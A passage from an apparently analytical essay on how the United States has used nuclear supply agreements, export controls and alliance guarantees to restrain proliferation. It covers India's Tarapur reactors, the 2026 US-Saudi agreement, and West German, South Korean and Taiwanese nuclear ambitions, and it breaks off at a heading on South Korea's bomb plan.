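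These amendments punish the target by cutting off aid. A country that buys nothing nuclear from the United States may still want its loans and weapons, so the amendments give Washington leverage over governments that a nuclear embargo would not affect. In the earlier model, they raise L, the value of what the target stands to lose. They also raise p, the chance of punishment, because the cut-off is now the default and a president who wants to avoid it has to act.

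Both amendments allow waivers, and presidents used them. In 1994 Congress made the penalties for a nuclear test broader and more automatic, and they took effect when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. Within months Congress let the president waive most of them. By the end of 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, it had lifted nearly all of them.

The third law, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (*Public Law 95-242*, 1978), dealt with nuclear supply itself. It tightened the conditions for 123 agreements and made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material a condition of continuing exports. It also ordered an end to exports if a state without recognised nuclear weapons exploded a device or violated its safeguards. In return, the act's statement of purpose commits the United States to supply reactors and fuel reliably to countries with effective nonproliferation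 policies.

Another part of the act made that commitment harder to believe. Under the U.S. Code, the president had to "vigorously seek" to apply the new conditions to material and equipment that America had already delivered under older agreements. Customers who had bought reactors on one set of terms learned that the supplier might change them. American supply had already proved uncertain in 1974, when the enrichment plants ran out of spare capacity and stopped taking new orders. A customer in this position has good reason to find a second supplier or build its own enrichment plant.

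Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear community, was slow to accept American demands for a say over reprocessing, and the two sides did not sign a new agreement until 1995. In the meantime, American presidents issued a waiver every year to keep exports going.

### Why one supplier's refusal may achieve nothing

Suppose two countries can each sell a reprocessing plant to a buyer that may want a bomb. In this example, with invented numbers, whichever country makes the sale gains 10 from the contract, and both lose 8 from the added danger. If neither is willing to sell, both get 0. If only one is willing, it gets 10 − 8 = 2, while the other gets −8 because it faces the same danger without the contract. If both are willing and each has an even chance of winning the contract, each can expect 5 − 8 = −3.

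Each country does better by offering to sell, whatever the other does. If the other refuses, offering is worth 2 instead of 0, and if the other offers, it is worth −3 instead of −8. So both offer, the buyer gets its plant, and both suppliers are worse off than if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A supplier may sincerely want to stop a programme and still sell to it, because refusing would only move the order elsewhere.

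India's nuclear test in May 1974 forced the exporters to face this problem. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had supplied India on the understanding that the use would be peaceful, and India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but other countries could still sell to India and to anyone who wanted to follow its example.

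The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, all nuclear exporters, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the group could commit it to rules that the treaty could not. In 1976 France dropped plans to supply a reprocessing plant to South Korea, and in 1978 it backed away from supplying one to Pakistan. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the president to seek agreement from all nations on common export policies (42 U.S.C. § 2153b).

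The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on any export from an agreed list and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group did not require buyers to put their other nuclear facilities under safeguards until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme. In 2011 it tightened the rules on enrichment and reprocessing exports. A recipient should now have the Additional Protocol in force or, for the time being, an approved substitute such as a regional inspection system.

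The group has grown to 48 members, but its guidelines are not legally binding. Members tell one another about some of the exports they have refused, so that a buyer can't easily turn to another member. In the two-seller example, this arrangement works as long as each country believes the other will also refuse. If the contract became worth enough to one of them, it could sell anyway, and the group could not punish it.

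### India's Tarapur reactors

General Electric built the first two reactors at Tarapur, a power station on the coast north of Mumbai, and they started up in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply their enriched uranium for thirty years, and India would run them only on American fuel and accept safeguards on them. American fuel deliveries continued after India's 1974 nuclear test because the plutonium for the test had come from another site.

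The 1978 act ended that compromise. It required India to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, which would have meant giving up its weapons option, and India refused. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license about 38 tons of fuel. President Carter overrode the commission because the Soviet Union had recently invaded Afghanistan and he did not want to push India closer to Moscow. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46.

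India had some leverage of its own. It argued that if the United States broke the contract, India would no longer have to keep its side, including the safeguards at Tarapur and the American say over reprocessing. The used fuel already there contained a lot of plutonium, so cutting off fuel supplies might have left Washington with less control over India's plutonium.

In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The safeguards at Tarapur remained, and India did not have to accept them anywhere else. When the thirty-year agreement ended in 1993, France, which had adopted the rule on full safeguards, stopped deliveries. China, not yet a member of the suppliers' group, sold India fuel in 1995. Russia, a member, did so in 2001 over the objections of nearly all the other members.

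Even without France, Tarapur would have given the United States little leverage over India. Its two reactors were small, and most of the others India was building ran on natural uranium, which it could mine at home. India also valued its weapons option much more than the plant's electricity. The American right to consent to reprocessing outlasted the fuel supply. The United States did not give that consent during the agreement's thirty years, and the used fuel piled up in storage under safeguards.

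### The 2008 exemption for India

The suppliers' joint refusal eventually hurt India more than the dispute over Tarapur had. After 1992 India could buy very little uranium or reactor equipment from members of the group, and its own mines could not keep up with its new reactors. By 2008 many Indian reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of fuel. The exporters then probably had more leverage over India's civilian programme than at any time since the test.

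In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement of full safeguards, at Washington's urging. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner as China grew stronger in the region, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. Any member could have blocked the exemption, because the group decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, but gave way under heavy American pressure after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons again.

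In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent safeguards. It also accepted a version of the Additional Protocol that critics consider weak, according to the Arms Control Association. The other eight reactors and the weapons programme stayed outside safeguards. Supporters argued that India would never disarm, and that inspectors would see more of its programme than before. Opponents replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs.

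India kept its weapons and regained access to nuclear trade 34 years after its first test, so a government considering a bomb could conclude that it can outlast the restrictions. Few countries could expect the same treatment, because few are as large or as useful to the United States. But China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, although most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group thought the group's rules forbade it. American companies gained little from the US-India deal. According to the Arms Control Association, none has sold India a reactor since.

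### What the United Arab Emirates gave up

In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The promise extends to plants that contain no American material or equipment, which consent rights do not cover. American officials began to call this commitment the "gold standard", and members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol.

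American leverage may not have produced the promise. The UAE had announced in 2008, before the agreement, that it did not intend to enrich or reprocess. It wanted reactors quickly and wanted other governments to trust it. The agreement turned a reversible policy into a legal obligation. A South Korean consortium won the contract to build the reactors, but its design used American technology, so the sale still needed American approval.

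Only two of the 26 American agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the standard, according to Jane Darby Menton's 2026 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. The United States did not insist on it with Vietnam, whose agreement took effect in 2014. It did insist on it with Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that both sets of talks bogged down.

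### The Saudi agreement of July 2026

Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the right to enrich, and the negotiations went on for more than a decade. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. A US intelligence assessment of September 2026 concluded that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out nuclear weapons, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

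The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed on 22 July. The agreement contains no Saudi promise to forgo enrichment. The two governments will instead carry out a two-year study, after which uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". Any enrichment would initially be limited to 5 per cent uranium-235, though the limit could rise to just under 20 per cent after a second study.

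Under the higher limit, a state that diverted its enriched uranium to a hidden plant would have about a fifth as many atoms left to remove as under the lower one. At 5 per cent enrichment, the 7 uranium-235 atoms in the earlier example are still mixed with 133 uranium-238 atoms, and about 132 of those must be removed to reach 90 per cent. At 20 per cent, only 28 remain, and about 27 must be removed. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 per cent.

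| | UAE, 2009 | South Korea, 2015 | Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible below 20% if a joint commission agrees | Possible up to 5%, later towards 20%, if both governments agree after studies |
| Reprocessing American-supplied fuel | Renounced | Needs American consent, apart from some research steps | Needs American consent |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Already in force | Not required |
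| Power reactors operating in 2026 | 4 | More than 20 | None |

Some press reports described a "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which Americans would run and whose machines Saudi staff could not examine. The public text does not promise such a plant. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) treats it as one option if the joint study favours enrichment. The text rules out sharing certain secret data, such as centrifuge designs. Even with an American-run plant, knowledge could leak during the joint study or through the Saudi nuclear regulator, and the Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down.

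The United States may have a lasting veto over Saudi enrichment, but that depends on terms that only the two governments and Congress can read. A scholar at the Center on Global Energy Policy argues that it has a veto in effect, since Saudi Arabia appears to have agreed to work only with American companies. If so, Saudi Arabia could not run a second programme without American consent. But the details of this exclusivity are apparently in two confidential side letters. Davenport notes a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

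If that report is right, the United States can delay Saudi enrichment by ten years but can't prevent it. This would be far weaker than the UAE's promise but stronger than no agreement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets Saudi Arabia start building a plant now if it can find the technology.

#### Inspections without the Additional Protocol

Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out. Inspectors could visit "covered sites", where the two countries work together, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. They could take environmental samples, and Saudi Arabia would have to give them a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reports that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi has called the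 inspection terms satisfactory.

The agreement is weakest outside the sites it covers. The Arms Control Association reads the text as giving inspectors no right to visit suspicious places elsewhere in the country, a right the Additional Protocol was designed to provide. Independent Saudi uranium mining would also fall outside the bilateral agreement. Complete American exclusivity would not solve this problem, since a government hiding a plant would not list it as a covered site. The IAEA can request a special inspection under its existing agreement with Saudi Arabia, but it has rarely used that power.

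This drops a usual US condition. Menton writes that the United States has required the Additional Protocol of its nuclear partners since George W. Bush's presidency, and that only Argentina and Brazil, which have their own joint inspection system, lack one. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, once wrote a bill with Senator Ed Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol and renounce enrichment.

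#### Would Riyadh have bought from China or Russia?

Rubio now defends the agreement by arguing that it keeps China and Russia from building the Saudi programme. The administration also expects it to bring American companies billions of dollars in business. It told Congress in a report that earlier policies of "inaction and indecision" had helped America's competitors, as quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. A customer that buys an American reactor also accepts decades of American training, servicing and rules. A Chinese or Russian seller would probably ask for fewer assurances.

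This argument is fairly strong for reactors. Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its first two from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Only the South Korean company is likely to need American approval, again because its design contains American technology. If Washington had insisted on the gold standard, Riyadh could have bought reactors elsewhere and kept its freedom to enrich uranium.

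The argument that a rival would supply the technology anyway is much weaker for enrichment. Neither China nor Russia has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules call for a recipient to have an Additional Protocol in force before it receives such technology. Russia also has a commercial reason to refuse, since it likes to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors and a Saudi enrichment plant would compete with those sales. So when the United States opened a path to enrichment, it was not matching a rival's known offer. The best defence of its decision is that Riyadh would not have signed an agreement otherwise, and that an agreement with consent rights is better than none.

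Critics worry most about how other countries will respond. The UAE's agreement allows it to seek new terms if another country in the region gets better ones. Iran, which has long objected to being singled out, now has another reason to refuse the Additional Protocol. If the United States sets aside the suppliers' guideline for a friendly country, Russia or China may feel free to do the same.

The UAE promised the most restraint and received the strictest agreement, while Saudi Arabia, whose leaders had talked about building a bomb, held out for looser terms. That also looks unfair to the UAE, but it has had four reactors built since it signed, and Saudi Arabia has none. If Riyadh really wanted nuclear power, holding out delayed it by more than a decade.

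#### Whether the agreement is in force

The U.S.-Saudi nuclear pact was not yet in force in early December 2026. President Trump had sent it to Congress on 24 August, and it was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted to block it. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley had introduced a resolution to do so on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026), and a Senate vote was still pending. They called the pact "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). The resolution needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but congressional aides from both parties doubted that there were enough votes to override a veto.

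The agreement might not take effect when the review period ends. Merkley said that the two governments had still not exchanged some of the required documents. Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, the 2020 arrangements under which the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco established relations with Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition. Saudi Arabia wants a path to a Palestinian state before it recognises Israel, so it could meet every nuclear condition and still not get its reactors.

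Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026), the agreement is likely to come into force, but the new Congress could make it difficult to carry out. It could, for example, set conditions on export licences, as Congress did with China.

### South Korea asks for looser terms

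South Korea has a better commercial case for enrichment than Saudi Arabia does. It has more than twenty power reactors, imports all the enriched uranium they use, and is running out of room to store used fuel. Its current 123 agreement with the United States, from 2015, lets it enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20 per cent only if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. For years Washington opposed using that option.

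Trump reversed this position in November 2025. In a joint statement with Seoul, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, within the existing agreement and American law. The statement did not give American consent to either activity. By September 2026 the two governments were still negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States had ruled out supplying the technology.

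The Saudi agreement lets Seoul argue that Washington has no good reason to be stricter with an ally that accepts more inspection. Saudi Arabia has no reactors and no Additional Protocol, but the agreement gives it a written route to enrichment, possibly with American technology. South Korea has had the protocol in force since 2004 and has far more use for the fuel. Legally, though, the two countries are in a similar position, since neither can enrich American-supplied uranium until Washington agrees.

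American officials who want to keep the restrictions can point to South Korea's past. The country had a weapons programme in the 1970s, and in 2000 its scientists secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, which the government did not report to the IAEA until 2004. Most South Koreans regularly tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own bomb. An enrichment plant would also make the country less dependent on foreign fuel, which would remove some of the leverage that helped to stop the earlier programme.

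## Troops, arms and alliance guarantees

An ally that can make its own reactor fuel may still need another country's troops. Since 1945 the United States has promised to help defend dozens of countries, several of which had the industry to build a nuclear bomb. It can restrain such allies because its protection makes a bomb less useful to them, and because it can threaten to withdraw that protection if they pursue one.

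### Why protection and threats get in each other's way

An ally that feels completely safe has little reason to want a bomb or to take a threat of abandonment seriously. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, points out that a guarantor gives up bargaining power when it reassures its allies. But he also finds that when a guarantor deliberately casts doubt on its protection, its allies start looking for alternatives, including nuclear weapons.

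A guarantor's threat to withdraw protection works best if it never has to be carried out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection is worth 100 to an ally, and a bomb of its own is worth 30 with protection and 70 without it. If the guarantor is certain to leave once the ally builds a bomb, the ally must choose between protection worth 100 and a bomb worth 70, so it holds back. If the ally builds the bomb anyway, perhaps because it hoped to keep the work secret, the guarantor leaves. The ally would then lose 70 instead of 30 by giving up the bomb, and the guarantor would have nothing left to withdraw.

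The threat to leave also fails if the ally thinks the guarantor might leave even if the ally gives up the bomb. This is the problem of a low *a* in the earlier model, and it is worse here because the bomb partly replaces the protection the ally would lose.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a state in a dangerous place can never be sure of its guarantor's future intentions, so it will want both the guarantee and a bomb. This differs from the usual view that alliances prevent proliferation by making allies feel safe. To stop the ally, the guarantor must threaten to withdraw its protection and also promise to maintain it if the ally complies. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on the guarantor's forces. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, draws on West Germany and South Korea to argue similarly that a guarantor who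 uses only promises or only threats encourages the ally to stay under its protection while secretly developing nuclear capabilities.

In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) finds it paradoxical that a threat of abandonment would stop a state from seeking a bomb if fear of abandonment makes it want one. The example suggests that the ally stops if it firmly believes that stopping will save the alliance. That belief is hard to create just after the guarantor has threatened to leave, which is the assurance dilemma again. Other allies may also hear the threat and begin to worry about their own protection.

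### What a guarantor can give or withhold

A treaty promise is easy to make but slow to undo. Lanoszka notes that ending an American alliance involves Congress and several parts of the government, and that about a decade passed between President Nixon's overtures to China and the end of the alliance with Taiwan. A treaty can also be vague: Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each member take the action it "deems necessary". A president can weaken such a promise without changing the text. Blankenship recalls that President Trump declined to affirm Article 5 at NATO headquarters in May 2017, which alarmed allies and members of his administration.

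Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional forces behind it. An invader would have to fight the guarantor's troops, which makes it hard for the guarantor to stay out of the war, and the troops might hold off the invader until reinforcements arrive. They also let the guarantor monitor the ally's military plans. A government can add or withdraw troops a few thousand at a time, so it can threaten a partial withdrawal more believably than the end of a treaty. However, every withdrawal gives the ally another reason to doubt the guarantee.

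Nuclear sharing gives the ally a role in the guarantor's nuclear plans. In NATO, the United States keeps control of the bombs on allied soil, but allied aircraft would carry some of them in a war. America's Asian allies have consultative forums instead (Frühling and O'Neil, 2017). Sharing may satisfy a government that wants influence or status as well as protection. The United States can withdraw the bombs, but the ally would probably take that as a sign of abandonment.

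A guarantor can refuse one arms sale and approve the next. But an arms embargo, like a troop withdrawal, can give an ally more reason to want nuclear weapons by weakening its conventional defences. Arms supplies can also make a country dependent even after it has gone nuclear. When the United States cancelled the Skybolt missile, Britain lost a weapon it needed to maintain its nuclear force and had to negotiate for American Polaris missiles instead.

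In a 2014 post on the London School of Economics (LSE) blog, Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser reported that public alliance commitments from nuclear states deterred attacks better than nuclear weapons stationed abroad. However, the protected country may find a written promise less convincing than a potential attacker does.

### Why West Germany looked for a bomb

West Germany had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on its soil. In 1954, in return for sovereignty, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government promised not to make nuclear weapons on German territory, but the promise did not cover production in another country.

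The Soviet bloc's conventional forces were much stronger than NATO's, and President Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. This worried the West Germans because the United States might not risk a nuclear war for them, and if it did, West Germany would be the battlefield. A 1955 NATO exercise simulating a nuclear war over NATO territory estimated more than five million West German casualties.

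In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". That autumn he predicted that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he moved his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to the defence ministry.

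By December 1957 West Germany had joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons, the only such joint project it is known to have entered. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after returning to power in France.

Lanoszka treats this sequence as evidence that the prospect of losing troops prompts nuclear ambitions. Adenauer had long feared the Soviet Union, and relations with Moscow had been improving just before the project began, so a growing Soviet threat does not explain the timing well. But Eisenhower never carried out the reported cut in Germany. He told officials in October 1956 that removing divisions from Europe would do unacceptable damage to Adenauer. The rumour alone was apparently enough to prompt the project, which also fits Gerzhoy's view that an exposed ally will worry however strong its protection looks.

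### What Washington offered and threatened

Bonn kept its options open after 1958. When President Kennedy asked Adenauer in November 1961 whether he would keep the 1954 promise, Adenauer said yes but added that the promise was binding only while circumstances remained unchanged. American officials looked into possible Franco-German weapons work until at least December 1962. They found no firm evidence of it but did not rule out a later German programme.

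The main American offer was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries. It would have given West Germany a role in handling nuclear weapons without having its own. France opposed it, Britain was reluctant, and the Soviet Union came to reject any nonproliferation treaty that would allow it. The United States therefore had to choose between a force that might reassure West Germany and a treaty committing the country not to acquire nuclear weapons. President Johnson's administration gave up the force in the mid-1960s and offered West Germany more consultation on nuclear planning instead.

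Washington also used its troops as leverage, though the best-documented threats concerned money. American soldiers in Germany spent dollars there, and by 1962 this cost the United States $749 million a year in foreign exchange. Washington wanted Bonn to offset this by buying American weapons. Strauss wanted more influence over the use of nuclear weapons on German territory in return for such large purchases. In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the German defence minister privately that the troops' presence depended on the offset payments. The next day he publicly promised that six American divisions would stay as long as they were needed.

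Bonn still fell short on its payments, paying only $267 million in the first year of a $1.14 billion agreement made in 1964. Lanoszka takes this as a sign that American leverage was weak. Blankenship, by contrast, finds that Washington extracted significant contributions from West Germany because the country was so exposed to attack. A government may also delay a payment because it assumes nobody will abandon it over an unpaid bill, yet still believe that building a bomb would end the alliance.

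Gerzhoy's most direct evidence of a nuclear threat is the American record of a February 1968 meeting between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel. Barzel led the governing Christian Democrats in parliament and was acting as an envoy for Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. According to the record, Rostow warned that if West Germany refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty and chose to defend itself with its own bomb, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed. Gerzhoy argues that German leaders then came under unsustainable pressure to sign.

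Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Strauss, by then finance minister, led the opposition because he feared that it would leave Germany "boxed in" (Payne 2026, *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*). Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, led the supporters. Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election and signed the treaty that November. Germany did not ratify it until 1975.

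### How convincing Gerzhoy's account is

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, accepted Gerzhoy's conclusion that American coercion and assurances together made German leaders back away from a bomb. He thought the theory also explained why twelve of America's 27 client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, which in some cases included large American garrisons and American nuclear weapons. A theory based only on reassurance cannot easily explain these cases. Nor can one by Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs, which predicts that an ally will lose interest in a bomb when a powerful guarantor shares all its serious threats and can deal with them.

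Miller asked how much assurance is enough, since Gerzhoy first emphasises troops and consultation but then describes Bonn's renewed interest in nuclear weapons after the Multilateral Force collapsed. This is a serious gap, because if nobody can say beforehand what would reassure an ally, any failure can be blamed on too little reassurance.

He also asked why allies start programmes at all if they can foresee the threats. He suggested that Bonn may not have expected such harsh pressure before American policy toughened in the 1970s. That is plausible for the 1950s. The secrecy of the project with France and Italy suggests that Bonn expected Washington to object, but not necessarily to put the alliance at risk.

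Lanoszka, who studied many of the same events, thinks coercion mattered less. He argues that by 1968 German leaders had already decided against a national bomb, so Rostow was threatening them over something they did not plan to do. Barzel's memorandum to Kiesinger about the meeting apparently left the threat out. Lanoszka also cites research by Jonas Schneider and Makreeta Lahti, who found that the Johnson administration preferred patient persuasion to ruthless pressure. The timing also fits poorly with Gerzhoy's account, because Kiesinger had already softened his language about the treaty during 1967, before Rostow's warning, although earlier American pressure could have caused that.

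Lanoszka argues that concessions from Washington and Moscow made the treaty more acceptable to Bonn, but that West Germany would not have signed without a change of government. This is a persuasive account of the signature, since Kiesinger's government did not sign in the nineteen months between Rostow's warning and the election, while Brandt's signed within weeks of taking office. But the decision to sign was separate from the decision not to build a bomb. American pressure may have ruled out a bomb for Kiesinger's government, while party politics decided when West Germany would make that legally binding.

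### Lanoszka's alternative: trade and technology

Lanoszka argues more broadly that alliances are better at preventing weapons programmes than at stopping them. An ally that has begun a programme has already accepted some risk and lost some faith in its guarantor. To reverse the decision, the guarantor has to restore that faith, often while the budget problem or policy change that damaged it remains. Threatening to withdraw more troops makes that harder.

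He therefore thinks a guarantor can best reverse an ally's programme by using the ally's economic or technological dependence on it. Refusing loans or reactor technology hurts the ally without exposing it to invasion, so unlike a troop withdrawal, it does not increase the ally's military need for a bomb. It can also slow the nuclear work. His main example of such pressure working is South Korea, which depended on the United States for much more than troops.

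West Germany is only a limited test of this claim. By the 1960s it was rich enough to resist much economic pressure, and the United States needed its help to limit the outflow of dollars and gold. Lanoszka can explain why nonmilitary pressure was weak there, but that does not show that it works better elsewhere. Washington did have one strong technological lever, as the West's main seller of enriched uranium for power reactors. If it never used that lever to get Bonn's signature, we can learn little from the case about how well the lever would have worked.

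### What the archives would have to show

Internal German government records could settle much of the disagreement, especially any that show when Adenauer and his successors decided against a national bomb and what reasons they gave one another. Gerzhoy's case would be much weaker if they decided before any American threat, or because France had pulled out. Notes showing that ministers dropped a concrete plan because they feared losing American troops would strongly support his case.

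It would also matter whether Barzel passed on Rostow's warning in person. He may have left it out of his memorandum because he thought it unimportant or because he preferred not to put it in writing. Kiesinger's papers, or notes of party meetings in the following weeks, could show whether anyone acted on the warning.

An American presidential instruction to withdraw troops if Bonn kept its nuclear option open would be better evidence than one adviser's remarks. The documents on offset payments do not provide such evidence, because the threats of withdrawal they record were about money. Records of the talks that formed Brandt's coalition in 1969 might show whether his side feared Washington's reaction or mainly wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc. Evidence that Bonn changed course over access to American fuel or technology would support Lanoszka's own theory.

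### What the statistics show about guarantees

A fair test of whether American protection restrains nuclear weapons programmes has to compare protected states with unprotected ones that had similar reasons and resources for a programme. Raw counts make protection look harmful, but they are misleading because the United States tended to protect countries that faced serious threats, and many of them were rich enough to build a bomb. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945, and more than half were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them, compared with only one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but Moscow also controlled its allies more tightly.

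Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that security guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to proliferate. In such a study, "significantly" means that chance is unlikely to explain the result, not that the effect is large.

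Reiter (2013), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, separated three kinds of protection, and the results differed sharply:

| Form of protection | Evidence that it reduces the motive to proliferate |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons stationed in the country by an ally | Strong |
| Alliance | Very limited |
| Foreign troops | None |

This is a problem for Lanoszka, who considers troops more important than stationed nuclear weapons and cites Reiter as evidence that troops matter. He could answer that his theory is about sudden withdrawals, so a study of whether troops are present would miss the effect. Guarantors also tend to send troops to the most threatened allies, which would hide some of the troops' benefit. But guarantors probably station nuclear weapons with the most threatened allies too, and Reiter still found that those weapons had a strong effect.

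In Reiter's theory, an ally may also refuse this kind of protection because it fears that foreign nuclear weapons on its soil will drag it into a war it wants to avoid. The countries that accept the weapons are therefore not a random group, and their willingness to rely on a guarantor may explain part of the result.

Statistical findings about guarantees depend heavily on which countries are listed as having had weapons programmes. Miller and Lanoszka both point out that many data sets omit West Germany's nuclear ambitions. A study based on such a data set would count West Germany as a protected country that never sought a bomb, even though it joined a weapons project while American troops and nuclear weapons were already on its soil. There are so few proliferators that adding West Germany, Italy and Japan could change the results noticeably. The other statistical studies Lanoszka reviews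 have mixed results, and one test of many possible explanations found only weak links between alliances and proliferation. Guarantees seem to help somewhat, but these studies can't establish which part of a guarantee has the effect.

### Doubts about American protection since 2025

European leaders began to discuss alternatives to American nuclear protection much more openly in 2025. Shortly before he became German chancellor, Friedrich Merz called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection. President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss how French nuclear weapons could help protect the rest of Europe, and Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said Poland should look at options related to nuclear weapons. In July, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent.

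In 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing US forces in Europe and announced possible troop withdrawals from Germany, Italy and other countries, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026). This gave allies a further reason to worry, and if Lanoszka is right, troop withdrawals are the kind of change most likely to revive nuclear ambitions. As in the 1960s, the dispute is about how much allies contribute to their own defence. Withdrawing troops for that reason would reduce an ally's protection without offering it anything for staying non-nuclear.

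So far the doubts have produced more interest in French and British protection than in new national bombs. Payne writes that the question of a German bomb only "seemingly" ended in 1969, but debating a bomb again is far from starting a programme to build one. Germany would also have to break or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb. It renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification.

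Surveys also suggest that Europe will not respond as a bloc. *NATO's Nuclear Types* (Herzog, Rodriguez and Sukin, 2026) polled the public in ten NATO countries and found strong differences between countries over how to manage the alliance's nuclear policy. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* reports that foreign policy elites in 24 countries allied with the United States, plus Israel and Taiwan, feared being drawn into an American war as much as being abandoned when surveyed in April and July 2025. Neither survey shows that interest in national weapons has risen. Showing that would require asking the same questions before and after American policy changed.

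European governments that prepare too openly for an American departure may encourage it. *What Allies Want*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, therefore favours European nuclear forces that add to American protection rather than replace it. It recommends that politicians who cite the fear of abandonment to justify defence spending also show that they still want the alliance.

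A credible French or British guarantee could keep Germany or Poland from wanting nuclear weapons, but it would also weaken American leverage over them, because an ally with another protector has less to lose if the United States withdraws. A second reactor seller weakens the first seller's leverage in much the same way. France built nuclear weapons partly because it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe, and Germans and Poles could have the same doubt about France.

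## How South Korea's and Taiwan's programmes were stopped

South Korea and Taiwan were poorer and more exposed than West Germany, and they relied on the United States for reactors, fuel and loans as well as defence. Each worked on a bomb while American protection was shrinking, and each backed down under American pressure, Taiwan more than once. American officials left detailed records of both cases, but much less is known about what the two governments were thinking. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, warns that South Korean records of the president's decisions may not exist.

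### South Korea's plan for a bomb

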